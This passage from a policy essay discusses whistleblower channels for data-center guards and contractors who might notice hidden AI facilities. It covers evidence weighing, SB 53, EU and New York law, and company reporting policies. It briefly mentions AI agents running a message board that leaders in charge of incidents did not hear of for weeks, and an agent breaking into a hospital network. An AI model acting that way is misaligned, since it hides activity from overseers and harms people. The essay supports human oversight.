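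Nights when nothing happens also count as evidence. Suppose the company has 30 sites instead of three, and only three of the 30 guards see a removal. A guard is more likely to see nothing at an honest company (98%) than at a dishonest one (80%), so each quiet site multiplies the odds that the company is dishonest by about 0.82. The 27 quiet sites lower the probability of dishonesty from 50% to about 0.4%. A compliance officer who collected only the alarming reports would overestimate that probability more than a hundredfold, and large companies would look guiltier than small ones because they have more guards.

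Whoever combines the reports therefore also needs door logs and work orders, which can be as useful as another witness. If 5% of honest removals and 50% of dishonest ones have no work order, a missing order multiplies the odds that a removal was dishonest by ten. If looking for an order takes ten minutes, a company can check a hundred reports in about 17 hours. If each report has a 1% chance of being right, the company should expect to find one real case on average. That is clearly worth the time if the case might be a hidden AI facility, but it may not be for something less serious.

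### What an internal channel needs

The report form should ask separately what the person saw, what they heard from others and what they think it means. Another employee can check a statement like "Two racks left through dock B at 3:10 and I found no work order" and combine it with other reports. "Somebody is hiding servers" is a guess, and three guards who have talked to each other may all make the same one. Separating observations from guesses also protects the driver who took the racks, who may have done nothing wrong.

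Contractors need to be able to use the channel without going through a supervisor at the vendor. A phone number next to the loading dock would be enough. The developer should also promise not to have a guard replaced for using the channel. Ganz and Koch recommend a rule, based on a California law, that treats any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. A developer could apply the same rule to its own requests to replace a guard.

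The reports then have to reach someone who can find out whose equipment it is, what it is for and how the AI system behaves (questions 3 and 4). A manager at the security vendor can confirm that a truck had a booking but can't explain why the servers left. The provider's office can match the cage to a customer and call them. A concern about a model has to reach a safety researcher who can read the agent's records and has the authority to stop things. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board weeks before the leaders in charge of incidents heard of it.

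No one who handles a report should be accused in it, so Ganz and Koch want the channel to be independent of executives and the legal department, ideally with the board in charge. SB 53 requires large developers to show the reports and the company's responses to officers and directors every quarter, but not to anyone accused in the report.

The guard should also get an answer. SB 53 requires monthly updates, while the EU directive allows seven days to confirm receipt and three months for a substantive reply. An answer such as "The removal had an approved order" does not break the need-to-know rule, because it reveals neither the customer nor the purpose. The guard also learns which removals are routine, so the next report will probably be more useful.

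A guard needs to know where else to go if the company does not answer or its answer makes no sense. In New York, workers who want protection from retaliation usually have to tell a supervisor and allow time to fix the problem before they go to a public body. They can skip this step in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent or they reasonably believe the supervisor would destroy evidence. A dated receipt from the internal channel would help a guard prove that the company had a chance to fix the problem.

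Going to the press is much riskier. The EU directive protects it in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time. AIWI wants to add similar protection to the federal bill for when other routes have failed. But Ganz and AIWI's founder, Koch, leave such protection out of their general recommendations for US law because it would have no precedent there.

### What the companies offer

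In 2024, news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the agreements. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that such an agreement can deter people even if a court would refuse to enforce it. Later that year, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, promised staff an anonymous way to report that the company was not following it. Reports about the officer in charge of the policy could go to the board.

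SB 53 has since required large frontier developers in California to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but only covered employees have a clear right to use it. LawAI thinks other employees are probably protected if they use it to report a violation of the law, though it is uncertain whether companies will give them access. Covered employees may use the channel to report a danger in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause. A researcher who used the channel to report an honest hunch could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them.

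Microsoft announced an anonymous channel for reporting misuse after it reviewed Unit 8200's use of Azure. The channel could help with question 3, though less so if Microsoft still does not read customers' files in such investigations. Microsoft described the channel as one for employees, and Anthropic made its promise to staff, so a guard employed by a vendor could not assume that either applied to them.

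### False alarms, leaks and retaliation

A channel that accepts weak evidence will receive many reports about nothing. These mainly take up reviewers' time, but reviewers may also stop taking reports seriously. It helps if they can close most reports after a quick check of the door logs and work orders, and keep the reports on file in case another site reports the same thing. Punishing guards for false alarms would be self-defeating, since even in the example with three sightings, half of all alarms would be false.

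Companies also worry about leaks. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could get a rival's secrets by hiring its employees. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, people in the United States may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law, so a report about a danger that breaks no law does not qualify. Site staff have fewer secrets to leak than researchers do, and they can reduce the risk by describing what they saw instead of photographing the inside of a customer's cage.

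Retaliation is probably the hardest of the three problems for a guard. An anonymous report that hardware left dock B at 3:10 can reveal who wrote it if only one person was on duty there. LawAI warns that companies can often work out who wrote a report when few people have access to the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying. The people who run the channel could hide the source by checking the door log themselves and telling managers only that they are looking into removals that month.

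A guard who is fired for reporting a concern can sue if the law applies. Under SB 53, a covered employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. In New York, a court can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. The court can also make workers pay the employer's legal fees if their claim had no basis. A guard who has just lost a modest wage may not want to take that risk over a concern about two racks of servers.

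### A right to hazard information

The US Hazard Communication Standard requires employers to tell workers about the hazardous chemicals they handle, so workers don't have to work out the danger from clues. Employers must label containers, train their workers and keep a safety data sheet for each hazardous chemical where workers can read it during their shift. The sheet describes the hazards, the protection workers need and what to do about a spill.

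Two of its rules would suit an AI facility particularly well. A company whose chemicals could harm another employer's workers on the same site must give that employer access to the data sheets and explain the precautions, so a contracted cleaner has access to the same warning as everyone else. A manufacturer may keep an ingredient's exact identity secret, but it must disclose what the ingredient can do to people. In a medical emergency, it must immediately tell the doctor or nurse what the ingredient is.

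A developer could put up a similar notice outside a data hall. It might say that nobody may restore power or reconnect a network cable without calling a certain number, and that no hardware will leave the hall this month. It would not mention the model, the customer or the task. The notice would make the guard's report of a removal much stronger evidence of wrongdoing. If it lowers the chance of seeing hardware removed at an honest company from 2% to 0.1%, and the chance at a dishonest one stays at 20%, a single sighting raises the probability of wrongdoing to about 17% instead of 1%.

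But a full data sheet is harder to justify and to write for an AI system than for a chemical. The chemical rules exist mainly to protect workers' own health. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network endangers the guard outside the hall no more than anyone else, so the guard has a weaker claim to be told about it. A chemist can also test a solvent once and write a sheet that is correct for every drum, while an agent may change during training and behave differently in a test than in use. In a rented building, the provider often doesn't know what the tenant is running, and the tenant may not understand its own model. Many of the entries would have to be "unknown". The developer could still list what not to switch on and whom to call, because it can decide both without understanding the model.
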